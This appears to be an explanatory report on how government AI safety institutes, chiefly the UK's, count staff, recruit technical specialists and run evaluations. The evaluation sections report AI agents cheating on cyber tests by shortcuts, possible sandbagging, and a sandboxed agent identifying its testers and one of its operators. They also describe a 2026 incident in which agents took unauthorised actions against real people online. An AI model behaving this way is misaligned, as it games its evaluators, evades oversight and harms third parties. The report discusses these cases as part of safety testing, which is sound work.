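# How government AI safety institutes are staffed: numbers, plans and technical recruitment

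## What AI safety institutes are and how their staff are counted

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems for serious risks. Most of these systems are large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. The risks include help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, and systems that act on their own in ways people cannot control. The institutes mainly use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or whether its safeguards hold. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. About ten governments now have an institute or a unit doing similar work, and each has had to decide how many people to hire for it and where to find them.

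### From Bletchley to an international network

AI safety institutes follow a British model. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. It renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The US government announced its own institute at the same time and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Japan opened one in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of such bodies, and Korea said it would build an institute. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

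Several of these bodies have since changed their names. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together as a "first wave". All three are government bodies that centre on technical expertise and have a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. They have no regulatory powers, so they mostly depend on AI companies agreeing to let them test a model. The EU's equivalent is a safety unit inside the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act. Unlike the three institutes, the office can demand information from companies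 and penalise them. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (Centre for Future Generations, September 2024), Alex Petropoulos argued that the AI Office is not really a safety institute, because the Commission designed it for something else and gave it that role later.

Araujo and colleagues sort the work of the institutes into three functions:

- Research means developing tests and studying how to make AI systems safer. The UK institute, for instance, has published results on whether models could assist cyberattacks or supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.
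- Standards work is more prescriptive. Staff write guidelines and protocols that they want companies to follow, such as the US institute's 2024 draft on managing the misuse of powerful models.
- Cooperation covers dealings with companies, universities and other governments, from the agreements that the US institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to the summits themselves.

Variengien and Martinet's *AI Safety Institutes* (2024) divides the work a little differently, into evaluation, foundational research and the exchange of information. Araujo and colleagues do not treat evaluation as a separate function because it contributes to all three of theirs. Designing a test is research, a test that many people repeat can become a standard, and governments can share test results.

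The number of people an institute needs depends on the work it does. Japan's institute announced that it would not do its own research and development and planned to draw on evaluations from partner institutes. The UK and US institutes set out to design the tests themselves. Twenty people might be plenty for Japan's institute but far too few for the UK's, so rankings by size call for caution even if every institute counts its staff the same way.

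### Why staff figures are hard to compare

*Global AI Safety Institutes* (Yoo, Noh and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, reports that the UK institute had about 100 people in January 2024, of whom some 30 were technical experts. Technical staff are the researchers, engineers and domain scientists who build, run or interpret tests; the rest work on policy, law and operations. The number of technical staff matters most for judging whether an institute can do its job, and the institutes themselves emphasise their technical role. In their joint mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the network's members call themselves "technical organisations". But the press often reports the total, and the two groups are not always easy to separate. A biologist who spends half the week designing tests and the other half briefing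 ministers could be counted in either.

Staff counts also differ in how they treat working hours. Headcount is the number of people working for a body, whatever their hours or contract. Full-time equivalents measure the same workforce in full-time posts, so two half-time people count as one. The two figures are nearly equal where everyone works full-time, but differ more where a body borrows staff from other organisations.

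Many institutes borrow staff because most are part of a larger host body. Yoo and colleagues describe the February 2024 plan for Japan's institute, in which the secretariat consisted of five teams from a centre within the host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Ministries were to contribute officials who held a second post at the institute or came on secondment, a temporary loan in which the home employer usually keeps the contract. An official who works at an institute one afternoon a week can be counted as one person, as a tenth of a post, or not at all.

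Finally, some published figures are planned headcounts, meaning the number of staff a body says it intends to reach. The plan may have an approved budget and a job advertisement, or it may be only a minister's hope, and a newspaper report may not make clear which.

An institute can truthfully report very different staff numbers depending on how it counts. Suppose twenty people work at an institute full time. Six university researchers work there for half of each week, and ten officials from the host ministry keep their old jobs and work there one day in five. The headcount is 36, but the full-time equivalent is 25, because the researchers count as three and the officials as two. If twelve of the full-time staff and all six researchers build or run tests, the institute has 18 technical staff.

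A second institute might have 25 full-time engineers and no other staff. It would be smaller than the first by headcount, equal in full-time equivalents, and clearly larger by number of technical staff. If the minister responsible for the first institute tells an interviewer that it will be "an institute of sixty", that figure includes 24 people who have not yet been hired.

### The first comparison, October 2024

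Three weeks before the San Francisco meeting, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the first comparison of the institutes' sizes. They reported that the more established institutes employed about 20 to 30 staff, most of them technical experts. They expected the AI safety unit in the EU's AI Office to have about 50. Korea's institute, which had not yet opened, was to have at least 30.

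These figures come from different kinds of sources. Allen and Adamson based the range of 20 to 30 on public statements and private conversations with government officials, without saying which source they used for each institute. The EU figure came only from private conversations, so readers cannot check it. The Korean figure matches a published government plan. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, the science ministry said on 18 October 2024 that ten people from the host body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), would initially run the institute with secondees from elsewhere. The institute would add about 20 recruits after 2025, for a total of about 30 staff excluding secondees, of whom only the first ten already worked for ETRI.

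The table sets these figures beside the two other counts from 2024.

| Body | Staff | Who the figure covers | In post or planned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | about 100 | everyone, including some 30 technical experts | in post, January 2024 | Yoo and colleagues |
| US institute | around a dozen | "staff", with no breakdown | in post, October 2024 | Araujo and colleagues |
| More established institutes | 20 to 30 each | staff, mostly technical | in post, October 2024 | CSIS |
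| EU AI safety unit | about 50 | the unit, not the whole AI Office | expected, October 2024 | CSIS |
| Korean institute | 10, then about 20 more | host-body staff and recruits, without secondees | planned, October 2024 | Asia Business Daily |

The range of 20 to 30 fits neither of the two oldest institutes well. For the UK, it fits only as a count of technical experts, but then it makes little sense to add that most of the staff were technical. For the US, Araujo and colleagues gave a figure about half as large in the same month. Perhaps CSIS counted NIST employees who worked for the institute only part of the time and Araujo and colleagues did not, but this can't be confirmed from either publication. The range is best read only as the rough size of a core technical team in the institutes' first year.

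Microsoft paid for the CSIS report, and that same month it had signed a letter urging Congress to establish the US institute in law. That is a reason to read the report's recommendations with some care, though there is no obvious way Microsoft would gain from a wrong headcount.

According to CSIS, most institutes were similar in budget as well as size, with around $10 million a year. The UK's had far more, about £50 million ($65 million), a figure CSIS took from unnamed sources. The American budget might also have risen steeply, because the administration had asked Congress for a further $47.7 million for the institute and related AI work.

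The UK institute's budget provides a check on its headcount. With $65 million a year, it would be spending more than $2 million per person if it had 30 staff, and $650,000 if it had 100. The second figure is much closer to that of the American institute, which had $10 million for a dozen people. This comparison is crude, since budgets also pay for computing and for grants to outside researchers. But it suggests that the UK institute had a larger staff than the others as well as a larger budget, and that staff numbers were similar only among the other institutes, if at all.

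Budget figures, like staff counts, are hard to compare. CSIS listed a Canadian pledge of C$50 million, about US$36 million, without a period. The Centre for Future Generations gives the period as five years, or roughly US$7 million a year, which puts Canada in line with most institutes. The €46.5 million often quoted for the EU was money the Commission moved from existing budgets to set up the whole AI Office. Petropoulos, who looked at much the same institutes a month before CSIS, listed "funding disparities" among his main findings. The two accounts differ largely on whether to treat the UK as an exception.

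### Does similar size help institutes to cooperate?

Allen and Adamson concluded that the institutes' similarities in size, funding and functions gave them a strong basis for working together. This is much easier to accept for functions than for size.

The best argument for including size is one CSIS makes early in its report: collaboration takes staff time, capacity and possibly money from every partner. An institute of four people cannot spare two of them for a joint testing exercise. But this is an argument for a minimum size. Two institutes of four people can do very little together despite being the same size, while an institute of a hundred and one of twenty-five can split a set of tests and both benefit. CSIS's own recommendations suit a network of unequal members. It suggests that new members might have to show a minimum of expertise and capacity, that members should consider dividing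 work by comparative advantage, and that those who contribute more should have more say.

Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI*, base their case for British and European cooperation on overlapping mandates and shared functions. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, credits the institutes with in-house expertise, an international focus and a government body's ability to bring parties together. She also proposes different groups of countries for different kinds of standard.

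The obstacles to sharing test results have little to do with matching headcounts either. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, point out that an AI company may be less willing to let an institute test its model if the results will be shared with nine other governments. Some results also bear on national security, and states share those only with close allies, if at all.

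Variengien and Martinet lend the inference some support, since they count unequal technical capacity among the main difficulties. Not every country can pay for people able to evaluate the newest systems, and a partner without them has less to offer. But the relevant capacity is skill, which total headcount measures poorly. Their remedies, lending experts and sharing testing tools, are also themselves forms of cooperation between strong and weak institutes.

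The network's record does not suggest that an institute's size mattered much. When the network launched, its members agreed on four areas of joint work: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to interpreting test results, and including countries at all stages of development. NIST announced that the first chair was the US institute, which had around a dozen staff by Araujo and colleagues' count. In July 2025 the members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. That October Kim Myung-joo, the head of Korea's institute, said that collaboration in the network remained strong despite changes in US policy (Choonsik Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, for the news service MLex). Kim is not a neutral source, but the members were still planning their next meeting, in San Diego that December, even though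 the UK institute had by then far outgrown the others.

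## What the technical staff do and which skills they need

Technical staff at an AI safety institute spend much of their time designing and running evaluations, and one evaluation can need people from half a dozen professions. The chemistry and biology team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes machine-learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists, according to the institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, a job notice with a September 2026 deadline. An institute with many technical staff may still be unable to run a particular test because it has no virologist, or no engineer who can keep the test contained.

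### One evaluation from start to finish

Before UK AISI staff test whether a new model could, for example, break into a company's computer network, they have to decide whether the risk and the model are worth the effort. In its first year, the institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the time. By December 2025, it had tested more than 30 systems.

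The question is still too broad to test, so a programme manager works with the researchers to turn it into a project with milestones, success criteria and a sensible order of work. UK AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) is a notice for this job. The institute wants someone who can turn "we should probably look into X" into a plan and who is confident enough to recommend stopping unproductive work.

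A cyber specialist then designs the tasks. Some are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a piece of protected data. Others use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must complete a long chain of steps. In its 2026 notice *Cybersecurity Engineer*, UK AISI expects the engineer to spend 60% of their time designing and developing evaluations, 30% on infrastructure, and 10% on research and writing.

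Biology tasks are harder to score because judging an answer about a virus usually takes someone who knows viruses, whereas a computer can check automatically whether a model has found a hidden file. UK AISI wants its virologist to write scoring rubrics, arrange reviews by other experts, and recognise when a model's answer only sounds plausible. Some AI models work directly with biological data, for instance to design proteins. For these models, the role described in UK AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* (2026) also includes finding out whether good results on a computer carry over to real experiments.

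Infrastructure engineers build the environment in which the test runs. A model acting as an agent writes and runs its own code, so the engineers confine it to a sandbox, an isolated system that it should not be able to leave. UK AISI's *Software Engineer*, a job notice for the institute's core technology team, lists work on sandboxes, the Inspect testing software, and the hosting of models that anyone can download. Building a good sandbox is itself a research problem. In an April 2026 experiment included in *Updates on AISI's work*, the index of UK AISI's blog, an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite the engineers' countermeasures.

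Testing a model before its release also requires the developer's consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute still has no legal power to demand a model. UK AISI says developers keep cooperating because its evaluations are rigorous and reproducible. The institute has an interest in saying so, but if it is even partly right, an institute with weak technical staff would eventually lose access to models as well as produce less accurate evaluations.

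Even with permission, engineers must connect the testing software to the developer's systems before the test can start. They also repair the connection when the developer changes something. For some tests, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute also arranges for the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to be switched off, so that it can measure what the model itself can do.

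Research scientists and research engineers next try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains why this matters. If a model completes a task, the testers know it can do at least that much, but they learn much less from a failure, since they may have given the model poor tools or too little time. Engineers therefore write scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, and decide how much computing power to allow. In 2026 UK AISI found that raising the usual limits changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 the institute published a comparison of ten methods for detecting it.

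The same model can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, so the team runs each test many times. Someone with statistical training has to work out how many runs are enough. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the range narrows to between about 21% and 40%. Another AI model often grades the results, and someone has to measure how reliable that grader is. In a notice from late 2025, UK AISI asked for skills in statistical inference and experimental design, as well as three years in a quantitative research discipline.

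Then researchers check the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets the same score as one that carries out the attack, and researchers can tell the two apart only by reading the transcript. The institute has built software to help search these records, but it may still need a cyber specialist to judge whether an unusual route was a cheat or a clever solution.

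Finally, staff report their findings. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts among the recipients. Developers need enough detail to fix a weakness, and ministers need to know what a result means and how certain it is. UK AISI wants its virologist to produce clear reports, briefings and recommendations for senior decision-makers in government and at other trusted partners. Researchers may also review a developer's own case that a model is safe. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 job notice for the team that studies whether people can still see what a model is doing, includes this review in the role.

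### What the job notices require

The UK institute hires for particular teams, so its requirements are fairly specific, while the EU and Korean documents each cover many kinds of work. In the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a single profile called "technology specialist" covers everyone from machine-learning engineers to forecasters. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* is a general careers page that sends applicants to the website of the host body, ETRI, for vacancies. The three institutes' requirements can therefore be compared only roughly, especially Korea's.

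| Post | Main requirements | Degree or years of experience | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: research scientist | hands-on research with large language models; research code | none stated, but a record of relevant work | open, mostly the second-lowest of five pay levels |
| UK AISI: research engineer | strong software engineering; some work with language models at scale | none stated, but a record of relevant work | as above |
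| UK AISI: software engineer | production-quality code; Python | none stated | junior to staff engineer |
| UK AISI: cybersecurity engineer | Python; experience in one area of security testing | none required; one example background has a year or more | not stated |
| UK AISI: virologist | virology or microbiology; assessing biosecurity risks | PhD or equivalent experience | senior |
| European Commission: technology specialist | one or more of ten technical sub-profiles, or a mix of skills | no subject or years stated | contract agent, function group IV |
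| Korea AI Safety Institute: general staff | a mix of AI research, model testing, safety engineering and policy | none stated | not stated |

Among the posts in the table, only the virologist's requires a doctorate or equivalent experience. For machine-learning posts, the UK institute looks at what candidates have produced. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team* (2026), a notice for the team that tests the safeguards on AI models, lists peer-reviewed papers at leading machine-learning conferences or journals as an example of the expertise the institute wants, not as a strict condition. The model transparency team will also consider blog posts and other public work. Judging candidates by their work makes sense because people can do important AI safety research without a doctorate, and many people with a doctorate in machine learning have never studied AI safety.

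Both teams hire research scientists and research engineers separately. On the red team, scientists usually choose the questions, design the experiments and take responsibility for the conclusions. Engineers build the systems that run the experiments at scale and keep them fast and reproducible. The division isn't strict, and both teams say in their job notices that they welcome people who do some of each. The transparency team also requires every candidate to be able to direct AI agents and check their work, a skill that barely existed when the institute opened in 2023.

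The European Commission's stated requirements are stricter for legal staff than for technology specialists. A legal officer needs a master's degree in law and two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years. A paralegal also needs two years. For technology specialists the Commission specifies no degree subject and no minimum experience, although function group IV is normally open only to graduates. The call doesn't explain the difference, but the Commission may have wanted to avoid excluding good engineers with unusual careers, or doubted that enough experienced ones would apply.

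Some of the European work has no British equivalent, because the AI Office enforces the AI Act. Its technology specialists may run evaluations, but they may also investigate possible breaches of the Act alongside lawyers and national authorities. This is why the ten sub-profiles include auditors and compliance specialists as well as experts in AI safety, security and computing hardware. Candidates need a good command of two EU languages, and the Commission counts experience of regulatory enforcement as an advantage.

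Korea's institute asks for familiarity with language models, including how to measure their performance and test their safeguards. It also wants people who understand development methods from safety-critical software, nuclear systems and healthcare. Engineers in those fields have decades of practice in showing that a system is safe enough to use. Their methods should help with writing guidelines and organising evaluations, though a nuclear engineer would still have to learn how language models fail. The institute also lists policy development and research on AI ethics, so a new recruit may well do no testing. It asks for English as well, for technical discussions.

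The UK and the EU also check skills in different ways. According to UK AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, applicants for technical roles go through one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews. The European Commission requires contract agents to pass a standard computer-based multiple-choice test and may also interview them. A coding test seems a much better way than a multiple-choice test to find out whether someone can build an evaluation.

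### Scarce skills and skills that governments already have

The scarcest skill in these notices is probably experience with very large models. UK AISI lists work on models of about 100 billion parameters or more as an advantage for research engineers. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. A model with that many can be too large for one machine's memory, so engineers may have to split it across several. Few people outside AI companies and the best-equipped research groups get to practise this. The institute may have made the experience optional because requiring it would leave very few candidates. The European Commission includes large-scale training in its first sub-profile but does not require it, and the Korean page does not list it.

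Many tests don't require this experience, because the developer usually runs the model and the testers connect to it remotely. It matters more when researchers want to retrain a model or examine its internal workings. Staff who have only sent questions to a model through its developer's interface would struggle to do either.

Governments already employ specialists in cyber, chemistry and biology. UK AISI lists the Ministry of Defence, its science laboratory Dstl, and the UK Health Security Agency among the useful backgrounds for its virologist, alongside universities, biotechnology firms and AI companies. According to UK AISI's notice, its cyber team includes people from Dstl, Meta and Amazon. State evaluators can also use national security information that an outside laboratory would not have, an advantage UK AISI cited in 2024.

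So a small institute could hire machine-learning engineers and borrow its scientists from elsewhere in government. The UK notices give this idea some support, because the virologist and the programme manager need not be machine-learning researchers, as long as they know enough about AI to discuss an experiment with people who are. But moving a virologist from a public health agency to an AI safety institute doesn't increase the number of virologists in government, and the agency may be reluctant to let a good one go.

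The idea fails for jobs that combine two fields. The institute's biological models post requires someone who has trained, adapted or evaluated machine-learning models and understands enough molecular biology to judge whether the results make sense. Pairing a biologist with an engineer would cover some of the work, but neither could easily spot a mistake that depends on both subjects. UK AISI's *Engineering Lead* (2026) describes another such job, for an experienced engineer who can build modern cloud systems and also work on government computers at different levels of secrecy. Someone from an AI company or a career civil servant may have done only one of the two.

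### Why security engineering has become a core skill

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the testing systems. In 10 of the runs, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. UK AISI published its account in August and found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

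The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access; they had not escaped from their sandbox. It had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, and the security team caught the problem through general monitoring after the agents had acted. In some runs, incorrect instructions also led an agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

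UK AISI promised three changes, and each creates work for technical staff. Engineers have to build finer controls on what a test can reach on the internet. Staff also have to build monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen, and respond to the alerts. Test designers need to check that each task is correctly specified and has a legitimate solution. The investigation also took skilled work, since staff searched the records of all 122 runs with software and then by hand. Alignment researchers, who study whether models act as people intend, later examined why the main model involved had behaved as it did (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). In its *Expression of Interest*, the institute has also invited researchers to get in touch if they have ideas for investigating the misbehaviour of future agents.

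The institute already had a security team, which found the problem, and had advertised for a senior specialist months earlier in UK AISI's *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer*. Another notice, UK AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, closed on 19 July, nine days before the alert. Its duties included working with researchers to find the security risks in new evaluations, and preparing ways to detect and respond to incidents. The institute evidently understood the need, but its precautions were not yet adequate for the models it was testing. A shortage of security engineers is therefore at most part of the explanation. More engineers would have helped mainly if they had taken part in designing this test and had been able to question the open internet access.

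The July notice also suggests a way round the shortage of specialists. The institute wanted a strong software engineer who thinks like an attacker, with or without a career in security, and offered to develop that person's security skills on the job. This widens the pool of candidates, though a new recruit still needs an experienced colleague to learn from.

The staff and time that the response required may be the most worrying part for smaller institutes. The UK institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most evaluation activity only around the end of September, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several of its teams worked on the changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. An institute of ten or twenty people cannot spare several teams.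 It could borrow security engineers from its host body or leave the most dangerous tests to a larger partner. But if it runs such tests itself, it needs people who can contain and monitor them, however few it runs in a year.

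## The United Kingdom: from one researcher to more than a hundred technical staff

By the summer of 2026 the UK institute had about 200 staff, at least half of them technical. Three years earlier, the ministry that later hosted it employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, then the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the figures for the years in between come from the institute's own progress reports and job adverts, and a few come from answers to parliamentary questions. The early figures can't be checked against separate accounts because the spending of the institute's predecessor was included in the host department's accounts.

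### Staff counts from 2023 to 2026

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023. According to his first progress report for the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD in April to join.

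By that autumn there were 14, according to a parliamentary answer from DSIT republished on the website Parallel Parliament. That copy is undated, but it refers to the "Frontier AI Taskforce", a name the team used only from September to November 2023.

In February 2024, Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers and a goal of 50 to 60 by the end of the year (*AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Yoo and colleagues had counted more a month earlier, about 30 technical experts in a total staff of about 100. The two counts probably used different definitions, since a cyber specialist can be a technical expert without being a researcher.

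A minister told Parliament on 19 February that "roughly 200 officials" worked in the AI Policy Directorate and the institute combined, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The directorate handled regulation, strategy and international work. If Yoo and colleagues' figure for the institute is right, about half of the 200 worked there.

The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) counted more than 30 technical researchers on its team. A week or so later, a House of Commons committee praised the "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to keep letting the institute recruit the people it needed, Research Professional News reported. Labour, which won the election in July 2024, did so. By August 2025 the institute employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to figures it gave the news site Transformer for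 *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Most of the growth in technical staff therefore came after the government that founded the institute lost office.

The figures for 2026 seem to contradict each other. In May the New York Times wrote that the institute had "roughly 100 employees", in an article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A few days later DSIT advertised for a director. The advert, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, describes an organisation of approximately 200 staff, over 100 of them technical.

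The reporters most likely mistook the number of technical staff for the whole workforce, since the institute can't have doubled in a fortnight. The newspaper's number matches the technical staff almost exactly, and a 2026 version of the AI Security Institute's "About" page also gives "100+ technical staff" and lists the policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The advert is the better source for the total, because candidates for the job needed to know how many people they would be leading.

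| Date | All staff | Technical | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | not given | 1 frontier AI researcher in the department | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Autumn 2023 | not given | 14 researchers | Parallel Parliament |
| January 2024 | about 100 | some 30 experts | Yoo and colleagues |
| February 2024 | not given | 23 researchers | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | not given | more than 30 researchers | AI Security Institute |
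| August 2025 | around 250 | about 90 staff | Transformer |
| May 2026 | roughly 100 (probably technical staff only) | not given | The Star |
| June 2026 | approximately 200 | over 100 staff | AI Security Institute |

The fall from 250 to 200 is harder to explain. If both figures count the same kinds of people, the institute's non-technical staff shrank by more than a third in ten months, from about 160 to 100 or fewer, while its technical staff grew. That is possible, but in December 2025 Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, described growth among policy specialists and operations staff as well as researchers and engineers (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*). It seems more likely that the August figure included contractors, people on loan or posts not yet filled. The technical count is more certain than the total, which is best given as 200 to 250 until someone publishes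 a breakdown.

In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity and resources. The minister's reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered international agreements but gave no staff number.

### Did the institute meet its 2024 target?

Hogarth's target of "a team of 50-60" only makes sense for technical staff, because the institute already had about 100 people in total by Yoo and colleagues' count. On that reading, the institute had passed the target by August 2025, when it had about 90 technical staff.

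It is less certain whether the team reached its target by the end of December 2024, because there are no dated counts between May 2024 and August 2025. Its growth rates allow two rough estimates. Between February and May 2024 the team grew from 23 to just over 30, or a little more than two people a month. At that pace it would have finished the year with about 48, just short of the target. Between May 2024 and August 2025 it added about 60 people, or four a month. If hiring was steady over those 15 months, the team reached 50 in October 2024 and ended the year with about 60.

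The institute therefore probably reached 50 between the autumn of 2024 and early 2025. If there was a burst of hiring in the spring or summer of 2025, it may have reached 50 later, but the delay would still have been only months. The institute later recruited well beyond the number it had planned.

Growth since August 2025 looks slower. Going from about 90 technical staff to "over 100" in ten months could mean only one or two extra people a month. However, "over 100" is a minimum that was already on the "About" page, and organisations tend to keep a round number like this long after passing it. The true figure in June 2026 could have been 105 or 130.

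### The "years of frontier experience" measure

In its first months the team preferred to measure its size by the total number of years its researchers had spent working on frontier AI. The total was 3 in June 2023, all of them Rajkumar's, and over 50 by early September. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023) reported 150 at the end of October, and by January 2024 the total was 168. Hogarth called this total the institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator.

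Counting this way made sense because a team of 14 depends heavily on how good each person is. Someone who has trained large models at a leading company can design tests that less experienced colleagues run and extend. A plain headcount would have rewarded the Taskforce for hiring junior staff quickly.

But total years of experience don't show how many researchers there are. Fifty years could be ten researchers with five years each or twenty-five with two. The number matters because one evaluation has more roles than two people can fill, however experienced they are. According to the October report, the research team's capacity had tripled. Its total experience had also tripled, from about 50 years to 150, so the Taskforce may not have had three times as many researchers.

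The measure also does not account for working hours. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford. If the Taskforce counted all his years of experience, it did so regardless of how much time he could give to the government.

The total years of experience rise even when nobody joins, because twenty-three researchers who stay in their jobs add nearly four years between them every two months. The total rose from 150 to 168 over about two months, so roughly a fifth of the increase may have come from time passing.

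The measure's most serious flaw, for an institute that tests for biological and cyber risks, is that a virologist with twenty years in the laboratory and none in AI would presumably add nothing to the total. Neither the September 2023 report nor the February 2024 one defines frontier experience, so it is hard to say how the team counted such specialists. As the institute hired more of them, the measure became a poorer guide to the institute's abilities. The May 2024 report gives the number of researchers but not their years of experience.

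If the 168 years and the 23 researchers cover the same people, the average was a little over seven years each, which gives a rough sense of their seniority. The first large language models were only about five years old at the time, which suggests that "frontier AI" included earlier machine-learning research. Geoffrey Irving, whose appointment the February report announced, had eight years in machine learning, at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

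### A start-up inside a ministry

Hogarth described the Taskforce as "a start-up inside government", and the institute still describes itself in much the same way. Legally, there was little unusual about the Taskforce, which was part of DSIT. The department's most senior official answered for its spending, the Treasury applied its ordinary controls, and the usual rules on conflicts of interest covered its appointments. It differed from other government teams in who led it, whom it could call on and how it hired.

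The team recruited senior people first. Gal joined in 2023, as did David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit. Jade Leung came from OpenAI that October and became chief technology officer the following spring. Irving and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, became research directors in early 2024. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 one potential recruit doubted whether the government would ever get someone like Irving. After Irving accepted, Hogarth named him, Summerfield, Leung and Gal when advertising the institute's vacancies.

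This only works if well-known researchers attract others, and the staff counts are consistent with that but don't prove it. The institute had also secured early access to companies' models, which a researcher might value more than a famous manager. Recruiting from industry can also create conflicts of interest. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, according to The Star.

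Alongside the scientists, the Taskforce hired officials who knew how Whitehall worked. Its director, Ollie Ilott, had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Hogarth wrote that building the civil service team had been as important as building the technical one. Researchers new to government need colleagues who can buy computing power, arrange security clearances and brief ministers, which helps to explain why technical staff remained a minority, at about 30% of the workforce in January 2024 and 36% in August 2025.

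The team's leaders also worked directly with the prime minister. As chair, Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the secretary of state at DSIT. Leung later advised the prime minister on AI while remaining chief technology officer. Such backing helps with recruitment because it gives researchers some reason to think that ministers will read their results. It also made it easier to ask companies for access. In 2023, the prime minister announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had agreed to open their models to the Taskforce.

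Civil service appointments normally require a fair and open competition, which takes time. In 2024 the institute told the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, that the people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution. The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission approved a whole class of appointments in advance instead of examining each case. The institute could then hire a small number of people itself, provided the roles were of an agreed type and candidates went through technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, raised the department's allowance, and has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

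The Commission describes these exemptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so people hired through them may have to compete for a permanent post or leave. It publishes exemptions only at Pay Band 2 and above, senior grades that few researchers are likely to hold. Its account doesn't include the number of people the institute hired this way.

The tripling of technical staff between May 2024 and August 2025 fits the timing of the new rules, but the rules may not have caused it. The institute was also becoming better known and could expect more money, and it had recruited at least 14 researchers before the scheme existed. Moreover, the Commission is describing its own success. It is safer to conclude only that the exemptions removed a delay that would have lost the institute some candidates.

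In May 2024 the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, to work closely with its American counterpart and recruit from the city where several leading AI companies are based. The institute can employ foreign nationals in many technical roles.

The institute was designed like a start-up but still operates within the civil service. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that rigid promotion structures can frustrate staff. Slow and restrictive security clearance can also keep experts who have not lived long in the UK out of classified discussions. This limits the benefit of hiring internationally, because the institute passes some of its most important findings to the national security agencies.

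### What the budget can and cannot buy

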